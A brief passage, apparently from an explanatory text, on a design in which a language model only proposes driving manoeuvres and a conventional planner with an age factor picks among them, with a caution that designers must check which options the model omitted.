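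A manufacturer could reduce this danger by having the language model only suggest manoeuvres and a conventional planner with a written age factor choose among them. The designer would still have to check which manoeuvres the model left out, because the planner can't choose those.
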